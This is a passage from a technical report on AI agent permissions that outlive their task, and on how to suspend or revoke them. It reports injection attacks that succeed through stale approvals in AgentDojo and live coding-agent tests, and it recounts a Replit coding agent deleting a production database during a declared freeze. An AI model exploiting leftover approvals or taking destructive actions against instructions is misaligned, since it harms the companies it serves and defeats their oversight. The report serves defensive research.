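| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Narrower approvals removed most of the risk. The few attacks that still succeeded with exact-resource approvals used something the user had approved for an earlier task. If the clerk once gave this kind of approval for a payment to supplier 1047's account, it would also cover a second, unrequested payment to the same account, because it specifies the account but not the purpose of the payment.

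Progent and PAuth address this directly by deriving permissions from the user's current request. PAuth's zeros need careful interpretation because the harmful action was always outside the current task, and any system that correctly limits the agent to that task has to score zero. Zhang and colleagues also built only the part of PAuth that ties permissions to a task, and used Progent's first set of rules without its later updates. The results show that the extra risk disappears when old approvals no longer count, but they don't fully test either system.

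The drawback is that the user has to approve the same action again in every new task. The study doesn't report how many more prompts this would cause. A company could reasonably let approval to read a specific file carry over between tasks but require a new approval for each payment.

### Live tests on three products

The AgentDojo experiments used simulated authorization, so Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with their real approval systems. These tests covered 55 cases based on Terminal-Bench tasks. In each one, the command stayed the same, but something it depended on, such as a script or software library, had changed since the approval. The altered code only created a harmless marker file, which showed whether the code had run.

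The researchers ran every case five times with an empty approval store and five times with approvals from earlier legitimate work. The old approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three products. The rate rose for four of the five kinds of change in Goose, which saves the least detail, and for three in Gemini CLI. Codex had only limited increases.

The biggest increases came when an approved script's content had changed, at 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. These three numbers are rough because only two of the 55 cases were of this kind. In the two largest groups, which replaced a program or a library and totaled 41 cases, the increase was at most 46 points.

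The live figure also measures something different from the AgentDojo figure. In the live test, the researchers chose earlier tasks that would produce the approval each attack needed, and kept only the 55 of 133 candidates in which the change demonstrably affected the command. The 24.9 points therefore estimate the added risk when a suitable approval is already in place, not how often ordinary work would leave one behind.

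Neither part of the study includes an ERP or CRM system. AgentDojo has a simulated bank, but the live tests involve only software development. The same problem could easily occur in ERP and CRM systems. If a manager permanently approves payments to "supplier 1047's recorded account" and someone later changes that record, the same approved call sends money to a different account, much as an approved command runs a changed script. An ERP system's other checks might catch the payment, so how often this would succeed is unknown.

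### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen access tokens to read the Salesforce data of many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

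On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other software with their own API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

The main problem was the theft of valid credentials from a supplier. The chat agent did not malfunction, and none of these accounts mentions prompt injection. Two of the affected companies show how much a stale permission added to the problem.

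Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, still used Drift to let website visitors contact it, so its token was not stale. But the token gave more access than a chat box would seem to need. On 17 August, the attacker used it to export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The token also worked from the attacker's own servers, although Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses. Limiting the token to those addresses would have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded.

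SpyCloud, a security company, is a better example of a stale permission. Its *Security incident involving a third-party application* (2025), a notice published on 27 August, describes the company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. *Salesloft Drift Incident*, a later SpyCloud statement, adds that the company cut off the token's access when it learned of the incident and that customer relationship data had been exposed. Drift still had access to SpyCloud's Salesforce data, apparently after the business relationship had ended. If SpyCloud had cancelled the token when it stopped using Drift, the stolen copy would have been useless.

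SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so the token may have been unnecessary for weeks or years. The wording could also mean that it left in the few days after the theft, though that seems less likely. None of the companies involved has published how many of the 700 organisations were former customers.

The stolen support cases may have contained more stale permissions. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. A token shared this way becomes a stale permission if it stays active after the case is closed, but Cloudflare doesn't say how old these tokens were.

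### The Replit deletion

The Replit case, in which a coding agent wiped a customer's production database, is a weaker example of a permission outliving its task. It happened in July 2025 during a declared freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent's write access was stale only in the sense that it still worked after the freeze had suspended the reason for it.

Two other faults probably mattered more. First, the model failed by acting against the freeze, and nothing outside the model stopped the call. Second, the agent was able to delete a production database, which is hard to justify for a coding agent even without a freeze. Giving it a separate test database would have prevented the loss, even if no one had remembered to withdraw a permission.

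The invoice company could make the same mistake at the end of a month. It might send the agent a message not to pay anything until the accounts are closed, but `create_payment` would still work. The company has to switch off the permission as well.

### How common are stale permissions?

Three surveys from 2026 offer some evidence, but all are connected to companies that sell security products and benefit when customers worry about agents' access. The figures below come from press reports on the surveys.

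| Survey | Respondents | Result closest to stale permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Delinea | IT and security leaders, and employees; numbers not given | 42% of the leaders had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended |
| Enterprise Management Associates, for Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | 21.3% based authorization on standing permissions |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | About a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls |

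Only Delinea's question covers access that continues after the work ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations withdraw permissions on a schedule, while others wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. The 42% therefore includes companies that remove access later or by hand. A session also differs from a task, since an agent may complete several tasks in one session or need several sessions for one task. The article doesn't give the exact question, so it isn't clear whether respondents thought of agents, chatbots or both. Only 36% of the IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it. Without that link, a company will find it hard to tell whether the reason for a permission still applies.

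The Cequence survey covers organisations that already use agents or are considering them. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 65% of them had an agent do something outside its intended scope. Of that 65%, 29.2% reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or a financial loss, which is about 19% of all respondents. With 202 answers, a result such as 21.3% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, even if the sample is random.

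The Cequence report claims that the growing gap between what agents are allowed to do and what they need to do is the direct cause of the 65%, but the published figures don't establish this. An agent can exceed its intended scope on its first day because its access was too broad or because the model chose the wrong tool. The claim would need evidence that companies with standing permissions had more such incidents than companies that check each action, and IT Brew doesn't give that comparison.

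Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, but the only expert it quotes works for Illumio. Three in four organisations had at least one security issue or warning sign involving AI in the past year, which could include events that caused no harm. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

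Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara suggests in the article that broad access tends to stay because companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". This is his opinion, not a survey result, but it fits the invoice example. The clerk notices at once if the agent can't pay INV-318, whereas nobody is inconvenienced if it can still pay supplier 1047 in April.

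## Which changes should suspend or end a permission?

The permission to pay supplier 1047 remained active after the task ended, the clerk moved to sales and the model changed. An expiry date would have ended it eventually, but probably not on the right day. The company can react sooner if its permission layer is notified of such changes and has a rule for each.

The layer can let a permission continue, narrow it, suspend it until someone reviews it, ask for a new approval, or end it. For the invoice agent, the rules might be:

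| What changes | Event | Source of the event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | All requested invoices have the status "paid" | ERP system | End |
| Task | The clerk cancels the request | Workflow engine | End |
| Task | The work moves from preparing a payment to sending it | Workflow engine | Ask again, unless the approval covered sending |
| User | The clerk leaves the company | HR system | Suspend everything that depends on her authority |
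| User | The clerk moves to sales | HR system | Narrow to what her new role allows |
| User | Her approval limit falls from €5,000 to €3,000 | ERP system | Narrow to €3,000 |
| Agent | A different model | Deployment system | Suspend payments until the company has tested it |
| Agent | New instructions, or a memory that affects payments | Code repository or memory store | Suspend payments until someone reviews the change |
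| Agent | A new tool | Tool registry | Block the tool and review existing permissions |
| Agent | A new sub-agent | Agent framework | Give it a narrower permission of its own |
| Object | A buyer disputes an invoice | ERP system | Suspend payment of that invoice only |
| Object | A supplier's bank account changes | ERP system | Ask again |

The move from preparing to sending is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that goes from testing its work to publishing it. Publishing changes a remote repository, but the model, memory and tools are the same in both steps, so a permission layer that checks only for new tools would not react.

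If the layer looks up a user's rights at every call, changes to those rights can take effect without a separate rule, so the lower limit of €3,000 applies to the next payment. If one agent serves several clerks, the company also needs a record of whose authority supports which task. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data security company Immuta, gives this as one reason why excess access is harder to manage in agents than in employees. When one clerk leaves, her open requests should stop while her colleagues' requests continue.

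The layer has to track which version of a record an approval covers. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier corrects the invoice, and the manager approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval. If the layer checks separately that a live approval exists and that version 8 is current, it can let the payment through on the approval for version 7. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this evidence pooling. Requiring a single approval to satisfy every condition prevents it.

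### Why the event must reach the permission layer

The company could tell the model about a change and rely on it to stop, but this works better with some models than others. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on eighteen service tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, could change while the agent was working. The prompt stated the authorization rule, but without a notice of the change, all five models mostly completed the tasks with unauthorized effects, even when one of their read tools would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

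Notices are therefore worth sending, but the layer outside the model still has to block the call. Santos-Grueiro also collected seventeen security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the agent's action, so reacting to changes would not have helped.

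### A ceiling and a list of changes

Zhang and Zhang separate two questions: whether a permission is still valid after a change, and how much the agent may do if it is. In their model, a user's grant fixes three things when the user issues it:

- a ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant
- a starting authority P₀, which lies within B
- a list of the kinds of change the grant may survive, which they call the transition envelope.

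As the work proceeds, software proposes the authority that the agent needs next. The active authority at time t is the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling:

Pₜ = proposalₜ ∩ B

Suppose the finance manager sets B to payments of up to €5,000 for matched invoices. If the software proposes payments of up to €6,000 to supplier 1047, the agent may pay that supplier up to €5,000. A proposal that only narrows the active authority always takes effect. Any other change needs evidence of a kind the grant specifies, such as a clerk's signed request. Replacing supplier 1047 with supplier 1052 needs such evidence because it changes the authority without narrowing it. No evidence can raise B, so a higher limit requires a new grant.

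The list of changes applies separately from the ceiling. If a change occurs that isn't on the list, the layer suspends the grant before the next protected call, even if that call is within B. For example, after a switch to another provider's model, the layer would hold a correct payment of €4,200 to the recorded account.

Replacing the agent's model is a reason to suspend a grant even when its ceiling already rules out large losses. A ceiling high enough for useful work still allows some mistakes. The agent could pay a matched invoice weeks early, or pay one that a buyer has questioned by telephone but not yet marked as disputed. The manager accepted these risks after seeing how the old agent worked, and the new model may behave differently.

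### The proof and its assumptions

The model comes with a short proof that changes to the agent can't extend its effects beyond what users have granted. For a call a that the agent makes in state S, the proof compares the effects the call really has, Eff(S, a), with the effects the permission layer has verified in the request, Req(a):

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The steps are:

1. The call does nothing beyond what the layer has verified in the request. This is an assumption.
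2. The layer allows a call only if the requested effects lie within the active authority.
3. The active authority lies within B because the layer has intersected the proposal with B.
4. Every effect of the call therefore lies within B. If all protected effects pass through the layer, the same reasoning applies to each of them.

The proof also assumes that a sub-agent's authority stays within a ceiling issued by a user and that the agent can't change the permission layer.

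Step 1 is the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent whose software loads a new network tool without updating the layer's description of the agent. The agent then runs an ordinary local test, but the test's output goes to an outside server. The layer applies its rules correctly, but to an outdated description of the agent, and this can happen any number of times. The invoice agent would have the same problem if the supplier of its invoice reader updated the tool to send copies to an outside scanning service. The tool's name and arguments would not change, so the layer would still classify the call as a read.

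The proof covers individual effects but not their combined result. If one permission lets the agent read bank details and another lets it send e-mail, the agent can leak the details even though each action stays within its ceiling. The proof that effects stay within B also doesn't rely on the list of changes, which is used to check whether the agent is still the one the user approved.

Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but no experiment. They haven't measured how often agents change in relevant ways, how often old grants cause harm after such changes, or how much work suspension would interrupt. Their six classes of change cover the agent's control software and memory, its tools, delegation, the task phase, untrusted content that becomes lasting instructions, and the enforcement software itself. They don't include a departing user or a disputed invoice, so the company would have to add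 both.

### A model upgrade

When the company replaces the invoice agent's model, the ERP role, the tool list and the €5,000 limit all stay the same. Saved approvals may also remain in force. Goose, one of the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues examined, matches stored approvals only by tool name, so they would still apply after a model change.

In Mellafe Zuvic's test, models differed widely in how often they followed injected instructions, so the company has good reason to suspend the agent's permission to make payments until it has tested the new model. The agent can keep reading and matching invoices under a separate grant that stays in force after the upgrade.

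*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that applies. The test results for the old model are still valid for that model, but they may not apply to its successor. The company could repeat the tests with invoices that include a changed bank account, a misplaced decimal point and a hidden instruction, then have the finance manager restore the payment permission.

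The agent must not supply the results itself. Zhang and Zhang point out that if an agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, an attacker who controls the agent can too, and the only dependable limit is B. Even an independent test mostly measures reliability on the cases it contains, so the payment rule has to stay.

Suspending a permission after any change to the agent, however small, would catch every upgrade, but it would also suspend the permission when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a prompt. Suspending it only when the agent's list of tools changes would avoid this but miss a switch to a new model. A workable compromise is to keep the permission in place for minor versions of the same model that pass the tests, and suspend it when the model provider changes.

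Zhang and Zhang warn that two small, permitted changes, such as a new software component and an edited setting, may together open a connection to the internet. They call this the main unsolved problem in their model. A provider may also change a hosted model without announcing it, and the layer then receives no event. The company can ask for a fixed model version and rerun its tests regularly, but neither guarantees that it will notice such a change.

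### A new e-mail tool

Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval or a new scope whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's schema changes, or the agent delegates to a sub-agent. They note that an agent approved for reading a calendar can later gain access to payments without anyone deploying new code. Under their recommendation, the invoice agent would need a new approval or scope if a developer added an e-mail tool so that it could ask suppliers about missing purchase orders.

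The ceiling handles part of this automatically. The manager's grant covers payments, so sending an e-mail is outside B and the layer refuses it. Someone has to issue a separate grant, perhaps limited to the supplier's contacts in the CRM system and to questions about purchase orders.

The company also has to reconsider the payment permission, because the new tool changes its risks. If the tool only sends messages, the main new risk is that the agent sends bank details outside the company. If it also reads replies, anyone who can write to the mailbox can supply text to an agent that can make payments. In that case, the layer should suspend the payment grant until the developer has separated reading mail from making payments, for example by removing the payment tool while the agent reads mail.

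A tool reply that the agent stores in memory needs more attention than one it reads once. "Supplier 1047 prefers e-mail" is harmless, but "use the account in the latest message" changes how the agent handles every later invoice. For Zhang and Zhang, the important question is whether stored content can influence a protected action. The company could keep tool results out of lasting memory unless a person approves them.

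### When the agent's owner leaves

The employee who set up the invoice agent may have owned it, granted its permissions, and been one of its users. Her departure affects each of these roles differently.

When an employee leaves, anything that uses her login or a key issued in her name should stop on her last day. Closing her account may not be enough, because a separate API key can keep working. Her unfinished requests should end too, and a colleague who still wants a payment she requested can make a new request.

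If the agent has its own identity, the company can keep the agent but needs to assign it a new owner. Surapani and colleagues recommend registering each agent's owner, operator, model, permitted users and tools, and right to create sub-agents. A notice from the HR system can then trigger a search of the register for every agent the employee owned, including agents the company might otherwise discover only when something breaks.

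Surapani and colleagues also distinguish four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The invoice agent could move from active to suspended when its owner leaves and return to active when someone else accepts responsibility. If nobody does, the company retires it. Retiring an agent withdraws its access but keeps its record, so an auditor can still find out who was responsible for a payment in March.

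The new owner shouldn't automatically inherit the old grant. If the former owner could approve €5,000 and her successor can approve only €3,000, the successor can't renew the old ceiling. A planned departure leaves time to settle this beforehand. After a sudden dismissal, the layer should suspend the agent immediately, even if that delays some invoices.

### Guidance from public bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, without setting rules, how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools.

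It does name two standards that could help. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) lets companies create, update and remove identities across several systems, so it could be used to notify those systems when an agent is retired. It doesn't determine what the agent may do. Next Generation Access Control, a standard for access rules based on attributes, lets events trigger policy changes.

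The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the feedback. The description still refers to the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. NIST intends to publish a practice guide eventually.

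NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its staff, more directly advises giving agents their own identities, tied to the user or system that operates them, and giving short-lived agents short-lived credentials. It also warns against too many approval requests. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on adopting AI agents.

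### Does frequent re-approval stop useful work?

If a company had to re-approve all 30 of its agent permissions after every change, ten changes a week would require 300 reviews. Employees would either stop using the agents or approve everything.

Many of these reviews are avoidable because the layer can narrow a permission without human approval. A lower approval limit, a cancelled request and a disputed invoice all reduce access, so a mistake causes a delay rather than an improper payment. Shajari reduces the number of reviews further by separating changes that could affect an agent's authority from those that do. Software records which permissions depend on which facts, then re-evaluates only the affected permissions when a fact changes. For example, a new CRM field might trigger a check of one permission without changing it.

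Some access can also return automatically. Shajari and the Zhang and Zhang model both let an agent regain authority within its original ceiling when the necessary evidence is available. When the buyer settles the dispute, the layer could restore permission to pay that invoice without involving the finance manager. This is safe only if the agent can't edit the invoice's status, since it could otherwise lift its own suspension. A person must still approve any access above the ceiling.

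The layer can also drop permissions the agent hasn't used for a while. Zhang and Zhang recommend this because active authority otherwise tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. But the rule could remove a permission the agent needs only at the end of each month. It also doesn't lower the worst-case limit, because an agent that earned a permission once can often earn it again the same way.

Model upgrades, new instructions and changes of owner don't reduce what the agent needs, so automatic narrowing doesn't answer the objection in these cases. A person may have to assess the change while invoices wait. Separate grants limit the interruption to payments, but somebody still has to run the tests and decide.

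The size of this burden in practice is unknown. Shajari tested the approach in one simulated trading setting and showed that the software followed its rules, but not how often people would have to intervene. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to approve again. A company can collect the same figures from its own reviews. If tests and reviewers repeatedly clear a kind of change without altering the permission, the company can add it to the list of survivable changes when it next issues the grant.

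## How can access be withdrawn while an agent is working?

When a company revokes an agent's permission, it has to notify every system that would otherwise accept the agent's calls. Some of those systems may also hold work the agent has already submitted. Suppose the authorization server issues the invoice agent a 60-minute token for the payment API at 10:00, and an administrator revokes it at 10:10.

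### A revoked token that still works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard also known as RFC 7009, describes the usual way to cancel a token. The client sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that client and then invalidates it immediately. The standard allows for a short delay before the cancellation takes effect on all of the issuer's servers.

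The payment API is a separate system, and its response depends on the type of token. A self-contained token includes its scopes and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so the API can check it without contacting another system. At 10:11, the signature is still valid and the token has not expired, so the API will keep accepting it until 11:00, as designed.

Other tokens are only references to data that the authorization server stores. The API has to check such a token with the server at every call, so it detects the revocation the next time the agent tries to pay.

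The administrator also has to cancel the right token. RFC 7009 requires servers to support the revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that supports both should cancel the related access tokens when a client revokes a refresh token. When a client revokes an access token, however, the server may leave the refresh token active, and the host program could then use it to get a new access token. The server also reports success for a token it doesn't recognize, so a success message doesn't prove that the company cancelled the intended token.

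### What faster withdrawal costs

Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest issuing short-lived access tokens that the client renews with a refresh token. If an agent's payment token lasts five minutes and the company revokes the refresh token at 10:10, the agent's access ends by 10:15. Each agent then has to request twelve tokens an hour, compared with one if tokens lasted an hour. If the authorization server were down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it would also stop.

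An API can close the gap further by asking the issuer whether a token is still active. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this request. The reply can also include the token's scopes and the person who authorized it. The request also works for self-contained tokens, so the company doesn't have to replace them.

| Arrangement | Longest use after 10:10 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 50 minutes | None beyond the exposure |
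| 5-minute token, checked locally | 5 minutes | Twelve times as many token requests |
| Online check at every call | Almost none | One more request per call; no decision if the issuer is down |
| Online check, with the answer stored for one minute | 1 minute | At most 60 checks an hour for each token |

A company can check an agent's permission online before some calls and rely on a short-lived token for others. Checking before every call would mean 600 checks an hour for an agent that makes 600 calls an hour, so developers are tempted to store the answers. At 200 payments a day, a check before each payment adds only 200 requests a day. Reading an invoice can rely on a five-minute token, since a few more minutes of reading usually do less harm than one wrong payment.

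### Signals between identity systems

The issuer can also notify the API of a revocation without waiting for the API to query it. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues described this kind of message as non-standardized. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that publishes login standards, has since produced the Shared Signals Framework, a common way for systems to send each other security events. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a session or a change to a credential.

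In the invoice case, the payment API would subscribe to events from the company's identity provider. At 10:10, the provider sends a signed event that identifies the session it has ended. The API verifies the signature, finds the tokens that depend on this session and refuses them. The withdrawal can take effect within seconds, without a check at every call.

The API must be able to match the event to a token. If the event identifies the clerk but the API stores only the agent's service account, it can't determine which token to refuse. CAEP's standard events cover sessions, credentials, devices and similar matters, so the company would have to define its own event for a finished task. Events can also get lost, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short even in systems that use them.

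### Handles that end with a subtask

A token's lifetime has no connection to the agent's work, which may finish much earlier. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, an experimental permission layer for coding agents that ties access to a single part of a task. In the running example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file of a program and then has to carry the change into a second file, `serialization.py`:

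1. **Request.** The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. It asks for the second file, which the task's written contract lists as available on request. A request can't add anything that the contract leaves out.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for this task, this file and one kind of action, such as writing.
3. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
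4. **Closure.** The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles, removes them from the tools it offers the model, and refuses any call that uses an old one.

The model may still have the file's name in its context, but can't use the name to gain access. PORTICO manages grants based on events from trusted software or an authenticated person, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched. The model can't close a grant by claiming to have finished, or extend or reopen one by giving an explanation.

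The contract could let the invoice agent request a payment handle for supplier 1047. The handle would close when the ERP system reports INV-318 and INV-325 as "paid", perhaps five minutes after the clerk's request.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten runs without breaking the task's rules. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the comparison system allowed it in all ten. In six further cases, a live model was told to reuse an old handle to write a file, change the version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the comparison system allowed them all.

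These were small, controlled coding tasks, and the comparison system had no way to refuse the later calls. The results confirm that closure works and didn't disturb earlier work, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access. A third system let the model see every possible action and checked the handles only when the model used them. It stopped the same six attempts, so the check at the time of use is enough to stop them, whether or not the model can see the option.

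Closing access early can also prevent agents from finishing their tasks. In tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with 42 of 42 for a system without revocation. Some contracts closed too soon or offered no way to regain access, and some models didn't request it again. None of PORTICO's 42 runs, including the failures, went outside the permitted scope.

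### A payment already in the queue

PORTICO's guarantee covers calls that come after closure. If the layer has already let a call through, it has to check the handle again just before the call takes effect, or revocation comes too late. The gap can be much longer than a fraction of a second:

- **10:08.** The agent submits a €4,200 payment. The payment service accepts it and puts it in a queue for the 10:30 bank run.
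- **10:10.** The administrator revokes the token and shuts down the agent.
- **10:30.** The payment service sends the money, using its own credential at the bank.

The payment service doesn't consult the agent's token at 10:30, so even an online check at every API call wouldn't have helped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list further places where authority can survive: tasks of sub-agents, scheduled jobs, tokens derived from the revoked one, and reservations that another system can turn into payments. They explain why an administrator could easily believe that everything has stopped:

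| What the administrator sees | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms the cancellation | A program received or attempted the request | Sub-agents and work in other systems |
| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped | The queued payment |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer treats it as valid | Calls already accepted, and derived tokens |
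| The payment queue is empty | This system holds no waiting work | A payment message on its way from another system |

In the Model Context Protocol, cancellation is a request to cooperate, so confirmation of a cancellation doesn't prove that the underlying work has stopped.

Shutting down the whole payment service would stop the €4,200 payment, but it would also block clerks who are still authorized to make payments. The company needs to stop only the work that depends on the withdrawn grant.

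### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang call this goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, here the clerk's permission for the agent to pay supplier 1047. The system is quiescent for that root when nothing can start a new protected action under it. Their procedure has five parts:

1. **End the old authority.** A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on access under it. Work already under way can still reach the payment service, so this step alone wouldn't stop the €4,200.
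2. **Find what depends on it.** Software lists the tokens, tasks, queue entries, timers and reservations that use the retired grant.
3. **Block it at every system that could still act.** Each system installs a fence, a rule that rejects any action under the retired grant from that moment. If the payment service accepted a payment irrevocably before its fence was up, it issues a receipt for that payment.
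4. **Account for work in transit.** Every message between systems has its own identifier. The software matches each sent message with one record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Otherwise, two systems could both report an empty queue while a payment was travelling between them.
5. **Reach a verdict.** The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" if something can demonstrably still act, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

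Whether the queued €4,200 payment goes out depends on when the payment service checks the fence. If it checks when the money leaves, a fence set at 10:12 stops the 10:30 payment. If it treats its acceptance of the payment at 10:08 as final, the payment goes out and appears in the report with a receipt. "Quiescent" therefore means that the company knows about every payment that got through and that no more can follow, even though some money may already have left the account.

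The rule for missing evidence matters most when a system doesn't respond. If the bank hasn't answered after an hour, an administrator can't assume that nothing happened. Under this procedure, neither waiting nor the agent's own statement that it has stopped is enough to change the status from "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

When access is withdrawn, an agent may continue work that has separate authorization. If another clerk independently authorized the same payment, the system can switch the payment to that clerk's grant after a new authorization check. The system must record the switch and can't expand the payment's scope at the same time. If company policy requires both clerks to approve, losing either approval stops the payment.

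Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases, and all ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker program confirmed a cancellation and then attempted an action it had scheduled earlier. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case where only the central grant had ended. With fences in place, the system refused the action in both basic cases, after a restart, and when a program was using outdated data. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

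The tests all ran locally, with harmless records in place of payments and no outside provider. They show that the logic works on the chosen cases, but not whether a company's bank, ERP system and workflow software would supply the necessary fences and receipts. The procedure also depends on a complete list of the systems involved, so the verdict doesn't cover a payment route that nobody has listed. In a company with older systems, the usual answer may well be "indeterminate", although the administrator can still use that result to see where to look.

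### Checking at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines the short interval between a successful permission check and the action it permits. If the payment service confirms the permission and then sends the money in a separate step, someone can revoke the permission between the two, too late to stop the payment.

The remedy is to check and act in one atomic step, as with the daily total. If the same database stores the grants and the outgoing payments, the payment service could use a transaction like this:

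```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM grants
WHERE id = 'G-71' AND active
FOR UPDATE;
-- continue only if this returns a row
INSERT INTO outgoing_payments (invoice, amount)
VALUES ('INV-318', 4200);
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the grant, so a revocation has to wait until the transaction ends. If the revocation comes first, the query returns no row and the service doesn't create the payment. This works only if the `INSERT` makes the payment final. If a payment can wait in `outgoing_payments` until 10:30, the service needs to repeat the check when it releases the money.

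Often, one system manages approvals and another makes payments, so a single lock can't cover both. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact payment. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step that records the payment. In tests with separate services, an ordinary second check just before the write failed to stop the write in all 15 runs in which the approval ended after that check, whereas CommitGate blocked it in all 15.

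The reservation can remain valid after access is revoked, until it expires, so the company has to choose how long it lasts. With a limit of 100 milliseconds and sixteen workers sharing one client program, almost no requests finished in time. Giving each worker its own program raised the share that finished to about 95%. A one-second limit still leaves far less remaining access than 50 minutes, and with it nearly 99% of requests finished even in the shared program, as long as the workers were changing different records.

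When all sixteen workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because the first write made the other approvals out of date. The company should therefore tie a reservation to the invoice rather than to a record that every payment changes, such as the daily total.

The check adds little delay. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval step compared with a simpler program that applied the same rules, and the whole process took roughly 50 milliseconds. Shajari limits the number of checks by applying them only to actions that can change a record or have some other material effect, rather than to every model output.

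In the approval feature of LangChain, a common agent framework, a person approves a call and the software runs it later without checking the facts again. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant records during the wait in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. With CommitGate and a check in the receiving service, none of the affected writes went through. The model couldn't have prevented the errors because it didn't run between the change and the write.

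### When access ends halfway through

A refusal at the wrong moment can also cause damage. Suppose the invoice agent pays INV-318 in four steps:

1. It reserves €4,200 in the daily total.
2. It marks the invoice "in payment" in the ERP system so that nobody else pays it.
3. It sends the payment to the bank.
4. It records the invoice as paid.

| Access ends after | What is left behind | Repair |
|---|---|---|
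| Step 1 | A daily total that is €4,200 too high | Release the reservation |
| Step 2 | The same, plus a locked invoice and an unpaid supplier | Unlock the invoice and release the reservation |
| Step 3 | A paid supplier, but an invoice that still looks unpaid | Complete step 4 |

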